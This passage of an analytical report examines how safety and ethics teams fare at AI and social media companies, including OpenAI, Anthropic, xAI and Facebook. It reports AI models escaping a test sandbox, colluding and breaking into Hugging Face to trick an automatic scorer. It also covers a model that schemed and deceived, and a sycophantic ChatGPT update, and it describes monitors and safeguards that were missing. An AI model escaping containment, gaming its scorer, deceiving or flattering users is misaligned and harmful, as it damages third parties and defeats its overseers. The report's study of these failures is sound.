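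A third group, the Frontier Red Team, tests what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. In March 2026 Anthropic placed it in a new Anthropic Institute, alongside the company's researchers on the economy and society. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run the company's policy work, leads the institute. Anthropic also has testers of dangerous capabilities in a public-facing part of the company, then, but their position on the organisation chart is weak evidence of how free they are to report bad news.

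The best-known complaint from inside Anthropic came from Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards and resigned in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI had quit that week with warnings. Sharma wrote in a letter he posted online that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other simultaneous crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

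The letter describes no specific incident, such as a launch that went ahead too early or research that managers cancelled, and Sharma saw the same weakness in himself and in society at large. Readers can't tell whether the pressure came from customers, competitors or ordinary ambition. His account of his own work is slight evidence against redirection. He had studied sycophancy and helped deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and in his last project he studied whether AI assistants could make people less human, a topic few paying customers would have requested.

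Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest precautions are now mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still says it would hold back if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

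The company replaced the old commitment with a promise to issue regular risk reports, publish a list of safety goals, and grade its own progress on them. It said it made the change partly because tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and because one company can't meet some of the highest security requirements without help from governments.

The revision did not change the alignment researchers' agenda, but it weakened their formal stop authority. Under the old policy, a researcher who found that a model had crossed a threshold could cite a rule. Now she has to persuade executives that the risk outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind. Anthropic could fairly reply that a rule nobody expects to keep is worse than none, because people are tempted to decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

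Anthropic's system cards contain some evidence that alignment work affects what the company releases. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic's own assessment found that early versions went along with harmful instructions from developers far too easily. Its engineers had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent this, and they restored them before the release. Because the problem was that the model obeyed too much, a team that measured success by how well it followed instructions could have missed it.

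According to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic held an early version back from wide use by its own staff for 24 hours while researchers looked for signs of misalignment. The delay was short, but a launch checklist aimed at customers would not have required it. Anthropic wrote both cards, and a company is more likely to describe the times it listened to its safety staff than the times it overruled them.

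### xAI

Little is known about safety work at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and most of what is known comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for much of the previous year. In the same month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Another said that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Each of those two statements comes from one anonymous source, and people who have just left a company may have grievances.

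Musk answered publicly that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and that he didn't want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, but if safety is everyone's job, it is hard to say who has to read the logs of an unreleased model, or whose promotion depends on finding something wrong with it. He also didn't say who could stop a launch.

Events shortly before this exchange make the staff accounts easier to believe. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, because users asked for them. Judged only on whether it followed instructions, the model was working well. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, which suggests that nobody at the company had been both willing and able to restrict it earlier. xAI doesn't seem to have had a substantial safety team, so this is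 not a case of a safety team being redirected to product work.

### The four companies compared

| Company | Where safety reports | Who can stop a release, by published policy | Recent reorganisation | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety | Company leaders, on advice from an internal safety group; the board's safety committee can delay a launch | July 2026: safety teams moved under research | Good on structure, from memos and signed accounts; poor on who makes the decision to stop |
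| Google | Responsibility team in global affairs; AGI safety group in DeepMind | DeepMind's Launch Review forum | September 2026: responsibility team left DeepMind | Good on the move, from an internal email; the fears come from unnamed staff |
| Anthropic | Split between safeguards, alignment research and the Anthropic Institute | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy | March 2026: capability testers joined the institute | Mostly the company's own documents; Sharma's letter is signed but names no incident |
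| xAI | No separate department, by Musk's account | Unclear; its risk framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers | February 2026: became part of SpaceX | Weak; the two harshest claims rest on one anonymous source each |

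## What harm gets missed when safety work follows the product?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so readily that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customer feedback didn't prevent the harm in either case, because the first users to try the 2025 model seemed to like it and no customer could see what the 2026 models were doing.

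### The ChatGPT update that people liked

OpenAI keeps changing the models in ChatGPT after launch. In less than a year, it made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for these updates combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the model spec, and whether users like it.

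The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update made other changes too, including to the model's memory of earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

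For example, suppose a user wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can answer frankly or flatter him. Say the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs ratings carry more than about 29% of the total weight. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and its training is more complicated than a weighted average of two scores. Still, engineers can reverse what the model learns by adding a useful signal, even if nobody wants the model to flatter users.

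Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which try the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the model.

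The expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version, were less happy, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had listed as something to look for. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process either.

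The company had to choose between a few people's unease and favourable numbers. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result therefore mostly confirmed that the training had worked, and could not show whether the answers were good for the people who liked them.

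The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports OpenAI's view that real use exposes problems that testing misses, since a weekend of use revealed one that the release process had missed. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so finding the problem this way exposed many people to it.

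According to OpenAI, some of the model's answers validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. It had followed the instruction well, and a real user with an eating disorder might have given the answer a thumbs-up.

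Kashmir Hill later wrote in the New York Times about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling". Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The April update was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain every such case. But these cases cast doubt on whether a company can rely on customers to report harm, because the person being harmed may be the last to object.

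### Had OpenAI redirected a safety team?

The GPT-4o release is good evidence that user approval could outrank expert judgment at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that a safety team had changed its job. OpenAI describes the uneasy testers as model designers, not safety staff, and neither of its accounts mentions a safety team that stopped checking for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block the launch covered misuse and, in the most capable models, severe harms such as help with biological weapons. One would expect roughly these tests from a team that had stuck to its threat model.

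Supporters of integration can fairly cite this case. The researchers who understood emotional reliance were too far from the release process to affect it, and moving them closer to the product might have helped. But if they had joined a launch team that managers judged by A/B results, they would have faced the same favourable numbers as the expert testers and probably lost the same argument. They also needed their own test and the power to delay a launch if the model failed it.

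Willison (2025), a software developer's commentary, likens OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison fits the training failure, where several harmless-looking changes combined badly, as often happens in software. It fits the release decision less well, because people had raised a concern and the company considered it but gave more weight to user approval.

OpenAI could have foreseen the danger of sycophancy, which its model spec already discouraged. But it seems to have underestimated how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a flattering answer is more dangerous than in a search for recipes.

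OpenAI's first response was rather limited. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised more testing and training against sycophancy, but it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose more of ChatGPT's personality. Satisfaction over several months is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, because someone who loses his savings on a restaurant may later resent the encouragement. But it would still miss the harm to someone who has come to depend on flattery and remains satisfied with it.

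In its longer account, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment even when A/B results looked good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even small changes to its models.

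If OpenAI has kept to this, the April failure gave more authority to people who object to a release. It also moved safety work closer to the product, since the company said personal advice would become a more meaningful part of that work. Safety staff who make ChatGPT less flattering are working against some of what users reward, and they need more protection from the product's metrics than most of their colleagues do. An outsider who saw them adjusting the model's tone might still think they had been redirected to product work.

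### Models that attacked another company

The July 2026 incident began with safety work. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards they would need before release. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, and by 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

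A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, played a smaller part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

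The attack on Hugging Face took a few days. Accounts that describe the misbehaviour as lasting months include earlier events, starting in the spring, inside OpenAI's research systems.

The models' attack on Hugging Face was a case of misalignment, whatever else went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated, found that the models already had a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems as intended, and were not mainly looking for them. Forlini reports that the models attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

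OpenAI's customers use its models with several layers of protection that the tests lacked. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and technical report on the incident.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it | In the July tests | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Customer products | Off | They would have flagged the high-risk test answers |
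| Product instructions and surrounding software | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | Replaced by a simpler set-up | The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Codex | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Most internal coding use and many training runs | Not running | The current version would have alerted security staff over a day before the breach |

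OpenAI said in its first disclosure of the incident, on 21 July, that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off. There is a good reason to leave the classifiers off. If a filter blocks every attempted attack, the test measures the filter and not the model, and a company could badly underestimate what the model would do once somebody got past the filter.

The same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not change the score, at least until somebody steps in. OpenAI still runs such tests under its extended monitoring. So the need to measure dangerous capabilities explains only one of the layers of protection missing in July.

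### What the 100-fold figure means

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. When OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT, that rate could fall by more than a factor of 100. If a model had made such attempts in 20 out of 100 runs, a 100-fold drop would leave attempts in one out of 500.

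Instructions written for a commercial product seem to make a model much less likely to attack strangers, which supports the argument that reliability work can also be safety work.

The figure calls for some caution, though. "Could fall" describes what OpenAI observed in some conditions, and the result may not hold for the next model. One passage of the technical report attributes the figure to the ChatGPT set-up, while another passage gives a similar figure for Codex and describes the experiments as preliminary. OpenAI also designed and ran the evaluation itself.

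It is also hard to infer from this result what would have happened in July, because the models influenced one another. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents (separately running copies of the models) that had communicated without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack. With a hundredth as many agents prone to start, the attack might never have formed, or one success might still have drawn in others, so we can't simply divide 700 by 100 and conclude that seven would have joined.

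The claim that today's monitoring would have given a day's warning has a similar problem. OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about the behaviour to catch. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged unusual activity that responders traced to these cyber tests. The staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped.

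### The warnings before the attack

Months before the attack, two employees told executives in emails seen by the New York Times that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the opening of the Times report. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

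This is the most direct evidence that the launch schedule overrode a safety concern, and the emails make it stronger than most anonymous testimony. The headline is slightly unfair, since the executives did answer. They gave the release date as the reason, which is more revealing than silence would have been.

The public accounts don't establish whether the two employees belonged to a safety team or were writing about the same tests that later went wrong. A release date can't directly explain haste in testing a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, although the tests that went wrong also covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

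OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. His statement appears in 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

OpenAI also missed warning signs in cases where no executive overruled anyone. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant that behaviour was, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded models after they used unintended methods.

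### Was this redirection, error or bad security?

Much of the sequence looks like ordinary error, but unclear rules also seem to have contributed. One team knew something in May that another team needed in July, and the people on call misjudged an alert. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. If nobody is sure who can stop a test, the person on call at a weekend will probably let it continue.

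Poor security engineering explains even more. Keeping a model inside its test environment depends on network controls and access rights, which alignment researchers don't usually manage, so OpenAI could have lost control of the models in July even with an independent, well-funded safety team. According to employees cited in 杨's summary, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions. The complaints are also older than the recent changes to the safety teams. Five people described staff warnings about lax security that began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

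Commercial pressure is still relevant, because the same people said that some staff thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, before the attack, wrote about the industry in general that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company in a hurry can neglect its security engineers just as it can redirect its safety team, and a break-in harms the victim either way.

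OpenAI responded to the attack by moving engineers into security work, the reverse of redirecting safety staff to product work. AsiaOne reports that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI's spokesperson said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. The engineers could be moved back when product launches pick up again.

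Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that an AI pursuing its assigned goal by terrible means is exactly what people had long meant by misalignment. These views are compatible, since someone can expect a kind of failure for years and still be astonished when hundreds of agents join in. But surprise is a weak excuse for OpenAI, because it already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, and two of its employees had pointed out that testing lacked proper monitoring.

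Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing, and they organise their safety staff differently. This counts against any explanation specific to OpenAI. The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team can't have caused the attack by OpenAI's models, because Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* dates the break-up to the end of July, after the attack. But all four companies are racing to release models, so commercial pressure could still be a shared cause.

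The case for redirection is therefore strongest on coverage and stop authority. OpenAI had built protections that worked well for customers but did not extend them to some of its most dangerous internal work. The pattern has an exception, because its monitoring covered most internal coding, which had no paying customer. An engineer using a coding agent may serve as a kind of customer, since he is there to notice when it does something strange, whereas nobody was working alongside the agents in the cyber tests.

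There is little sign that OpenAI's safety researchers had abandoned the problem. Korbak and colleagues had been working on how to monitor models' reasoning, but OpenAI had not yet applied that safeguard in the tests, where it was needed.

The outside investigation can't settle why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand how the models had behaved. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the first signs staff saw in May, the decision in June to let the tests continue and the executives' reply about release dates.

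## What happened to integrity and ethics teams at social media and software companies?

Social media companies were hiring people to limit the harm from their products years before ChatGPT existed. How those people fared is best documented at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former member of its civic integrity team, gave members of Congress and journalists more than 1,300 internal documents, and Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen told the Senate that the choices Facebook's leaders were making were "a huge problem". The collection therefore probably shows the company largely as its integrity staff saw it.

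### How a growth measure limited Facebook's remedies

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

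Facebook measured progress toward the goal by scoring "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a puppy photo with 100 likes and two long comments would score 160 points. A post insulting the supporters of a rival party would score 560 if it got 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 long comments from people arguing. Comments earned the same points whether people were arguing or having a friendly conversation, so a feed built to maximise MSI would favour the insult.

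The change did roughly what Facebook wanted commercially. Time on the site fell, but comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But the company's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the change had led them to increase their share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

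Integrity staff proposed several remedies, including removing "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook could therefore reject a change meant to reduce harm because it lowered MSI, a measure the company had introduced partly for its users' well-being.

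Integrity staff also tracked growth in their own experiments. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, describes a month-long test of three ways to slow inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. None of the three required judging what a post said, which was useful where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its classifiers missed a lot. The test applied the changes to 3% of users and kept another 1% as a control. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

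It was reasonable to measure the change's effect on engagement, and a team that ignored it would have persuaded nobody. But by Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg came close to treating growth as a limit that no amount of harm outweighs, rather than as one consideration among several. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice-president, told CBS News that Zuckerberg "chose to stick with the growth side of the business". Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's content policy, said in a statement carried by Fortune (2021) that the company had never put engagement ahead of safety. Both claims are too strong, since Facebook adopted the change for the posts where false content seemed most dangerous but refused to go further if engagement would fall much.

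### The angry emoji

Integrity staff at Facebook faced obstacles besides growth. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Staff proposed giving those reactions less weight, but some colleagues replied that anger is a "core human emotion" and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to apply the change worldwide, which a staff member later attributed to caution about treating some emotions differently from others. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complains that Merrill and Oremus's headline makes Facebook seem to have singled out anger, when it had given all five new reactions the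 same weight.

In 2020 further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions that year, and in September it stopped counting angry ones. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Integrity staff had spent more than a year arguing over a trade-off that didn't exist in this case. They had needed strong evidence to lower the weight, though Facebook seems to have originally set it at five likes without requiring any evidence.

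The ranking system also undermined some of Facebook's measures against harmful posts. Its algorithms could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even when halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed. BusinessLIVE's *Facebook struggling to attract younger users, documents show* (2021) lists other obstacles for a team working on harmful posts, including too few staff and limits on what it could build.

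### Did spreading the team out widen its influence?

A month after the 2020 election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team. Former employees said the team's members had taken an informal oath to put the public's interest ahead of the company's. Heath reported in The Information that the roughly 300 staff would join a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under vice-president Guy Rosen. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led the team, was on leave and expected to look for another role.

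Facebook said that it had reassigned the staff to spread their experience across the company. This argument is reasonable and resembles the one for placing OpenAI's risk specialists beside its engineers. Methods for slowing false rumours about polling stations may also work on those about vaccines, and someone who sits with the health team is better placed to get them adopted. Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) adds that the company's safety and security staff had grown from 35,000 to more than 40,000, though that total can rise while the number of people working on any one problem falls.

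Facebook's election staffing does seem to have fallen. Its core election team had more than 300 people in 2020, but by mid-2022 only about 60 were working mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Others split their time between elections and other projects, which is consistent with Facebook's explanation, and midterms may need fewer people than a presidential election.

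Meta's plans are better evidence than the number of people it assigned. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes Chakrabarti's complaint that the company's plans for the 2022 midterms mentioned no temporary changes to ranking, which he called "a big step backwards from 2020". He had led the old team and may have been biased in its favor, but his complaint is specific.

Five weeks after Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Facebook hurried to restore emergency measures that it had lifted, including a cap on the weight of live video, which could otherwise rise to 600 times its usual value. The team, if intact, might have argued for keeping the cap, but it might also have lost. Zuckerberg had set his condition about MSI eight months before the reorganisation, when the team still existed, and being a separate team had not given it the authority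 to overrule him.

The team also had to deal with public policy staff, who managed relations with governments. According to an internal Facebook note, these staff usually reviewed major changes to the algorithms. Their advice also seems to have regularly influenced how the company treated publishers who repeatedly spread misinformation, because some were "sensitive" or likely to retaliate. The same could happen to Google's responsibility team in global affairs.

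### Where other ethics teams' work went

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had publicly praised it (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and had advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. A team that judged its work by customer satisfaction might have recommended the filter, since some customers would presumably have used it. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere in the company.

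Meta's separate Responsible AI team moved more directly into product work. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was moving most of the team to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would keep supporting responsible development across the company. They may well have done so, but most of them now took their priorities from a group whose main job was to build and release AI products.

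Microsoft had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020. It moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven, and laid off the rest in March 2023, according to Platformer. At the time of the first cut, a vice-president told staff that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, and that product teams would now do more of the ethics work. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules. Former ethics and society team members said their job had been to turn such rules into decisions about actual products.

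Twitter stopped much of the work. Days after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of a small team that studied harm from Twitter's own algorithms. No other group is known to have taken over that research. Trust and safety, which dealt with abuse on the site, was cut much less at first, by about 15% according to its head at the time. A company cutting costs can more easily do without people who look for problems than people who deal with the ones users are already reporting.

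In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new features for risks to privacy and society. Human reviewers previously had to approve many changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. That could free reviewers for the cases that need them, provided that the system can identify those cases from a product team's answers, which won't mention dangers the team hasn't thought of.

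### What ethics staff told researchers

Three interview studies cover the daily work behind such announcements. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners", employees whose job is to get ethics taken seriously across a company. Rakova, Yang and colleagues, in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), and Ali, Christin and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed people working on responsible AI.

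| Study | People interviewed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, nearly all team leaders or senior staff, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Interviews, fieldwork and analysis of documents |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 in 19 organisations, 11 of them volunteering time outside their official jobs | Interviews in late 2019, then a conference workshop with 13 small groups |
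| Ali and colleagues | 25, including four machine learning staff with no ethics role | Interviews, plus about 40 hours observing talks and conferences in 2022 |

None of these samples is random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. Their findings could be too negative if frustrated people were more willing to talk, or too positive if the people with the worst experiences had signed the strictest agreements. Rakova and colleagues found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, and worked in the field themselves. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, later led the algorithm team that Twitter laid off.

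Ethics staff met little hostility. One told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly but might say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the schedule and often the money for new data, and many asked for an ethics review only after engineers had trained the model. Reviews went better when a product was still an idea. This supports Mark Chen's case for involving OpenAI's safety staff earlier, although the people who wanted early involvement also wanted the authority to require changes. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, a research leader said that if an ethics process gets in the way without adding value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

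All three groups of interviewees had trouble with metrics. The meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended nearly always turned to how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were most commonly judged on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, and some thought a misleading metric was a bigger threat than having none.

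James, an intern in Ali and colleagues' study, worked at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw any that was strong enough. Engineers given a tool for comparing a model's accuracy across demographic groups would ask whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and there was no agreed answer.

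The idea that AI safety teams' goals move toward numbers the company already tracks rests mostly on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In these interviews, people in a related job say directly that this happened to them. The interviews don't show how much work it displaced, since none of the researchers measured staff time.

The evidence on reorganisation comes mainly from Ali and colleagues. One intern, James, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Reorganisations disrupt everyone, but they are especially hard on people who have no formal power and rely on colleagues they know to get things done. Rakova and colleagues found the same dependence on trusted contacts, and some of their interviewees had left their organisations within a year. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that a company can also use a reorganisation to show outsiders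 it takes ethics seriously, by announcing a new ethics initiative. This is symbolic compliance if the initiative changes nothing else.

### Selling ethics as a better product

Many ethics staff coped by presenting their work as quality improvement. Kate, who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told product teams "I'm here to help you make a better product", because everyone could support that. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues spoke to argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterward.

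This approach does seem to get people heard. A trust and safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study often had to reassure engineers who feared fairness work would make their models less accurate, and he found that in practice it didn't. Facebook's decision on the angry emoji also followed research on what users disliked. Earlier evidence about misinformation had not settled the matter.

But the argument works only for problems that make the product worse for its users. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees gave examples where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to the feature. Groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop likewise wanted companies to ask first whether a system should exist, and to give people at many levels a veto that other considerations could not override.

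Ethics staff who rely on the language of product quality may also come to accept its limits. Metcalf and colleagues worried that checklists and software tools, which engineers find easy to adopt, would give companies the impression that ethics "has been done". Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, concluded that these employees manage the tensions in their work rather than resolve them, while protecting the company's profits. According to Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies*, the pressure to fit in makes them less able to object.

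On this evidence, ethics staff gained influence over how companies built products and gave up some influence over whether to build them. The studies can't establish how worthwhile that trade was. Kate may have prevented more harm than a colleague who said "ethics" and was turned away, but nobody compared their results. Ethics staff could also be unknown to the people they needed to influence. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Of the six who replied, only one had.

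### Harm that has already happened

Unlike AI safety teams, Facebook's integrity staff worked on harm that was already reaching users. They could count angry reactions, survey people about their feeds, and change the ranking for 1% of users to see what happened. James was looking for a link between his company's platform and harm that had already occurred.

A team studying whether a future model might sabotage its developers has no such users to survey. *Ethics Owners* lists "nonmeasurable impact" among the tensions its subjects faced, and impact is even harder to measure when the harm has never happened. Facebook's staff needed more than a year to win an argument about an emoji, even with billions of clicks to analyse, so a researcher with a few odd test results can expect a harder time.

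The comparison may also be too pessimistic in some respects. Some heads of AI companies say openly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but Zuckerberg never said anything like that about the News Feed. Safety frameworks set thresholds in advance, whereas Facebook's staff had no agreed level of misinformation at which the company would have to change its ranking.

Even so, after Facebook's staff lost an argument in 2019, the continuing harm produced more evidence, and by late 2020 they had enough to win. Safety frameworks don't provide that advantage. A safety team that loses an argument about a rare but disastrous failure may see no sign of it for years, and its managers could reasonably take that as a sign that they had been right.

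## What do banks, aviation and spaceflight show about keeping a safety function independent?

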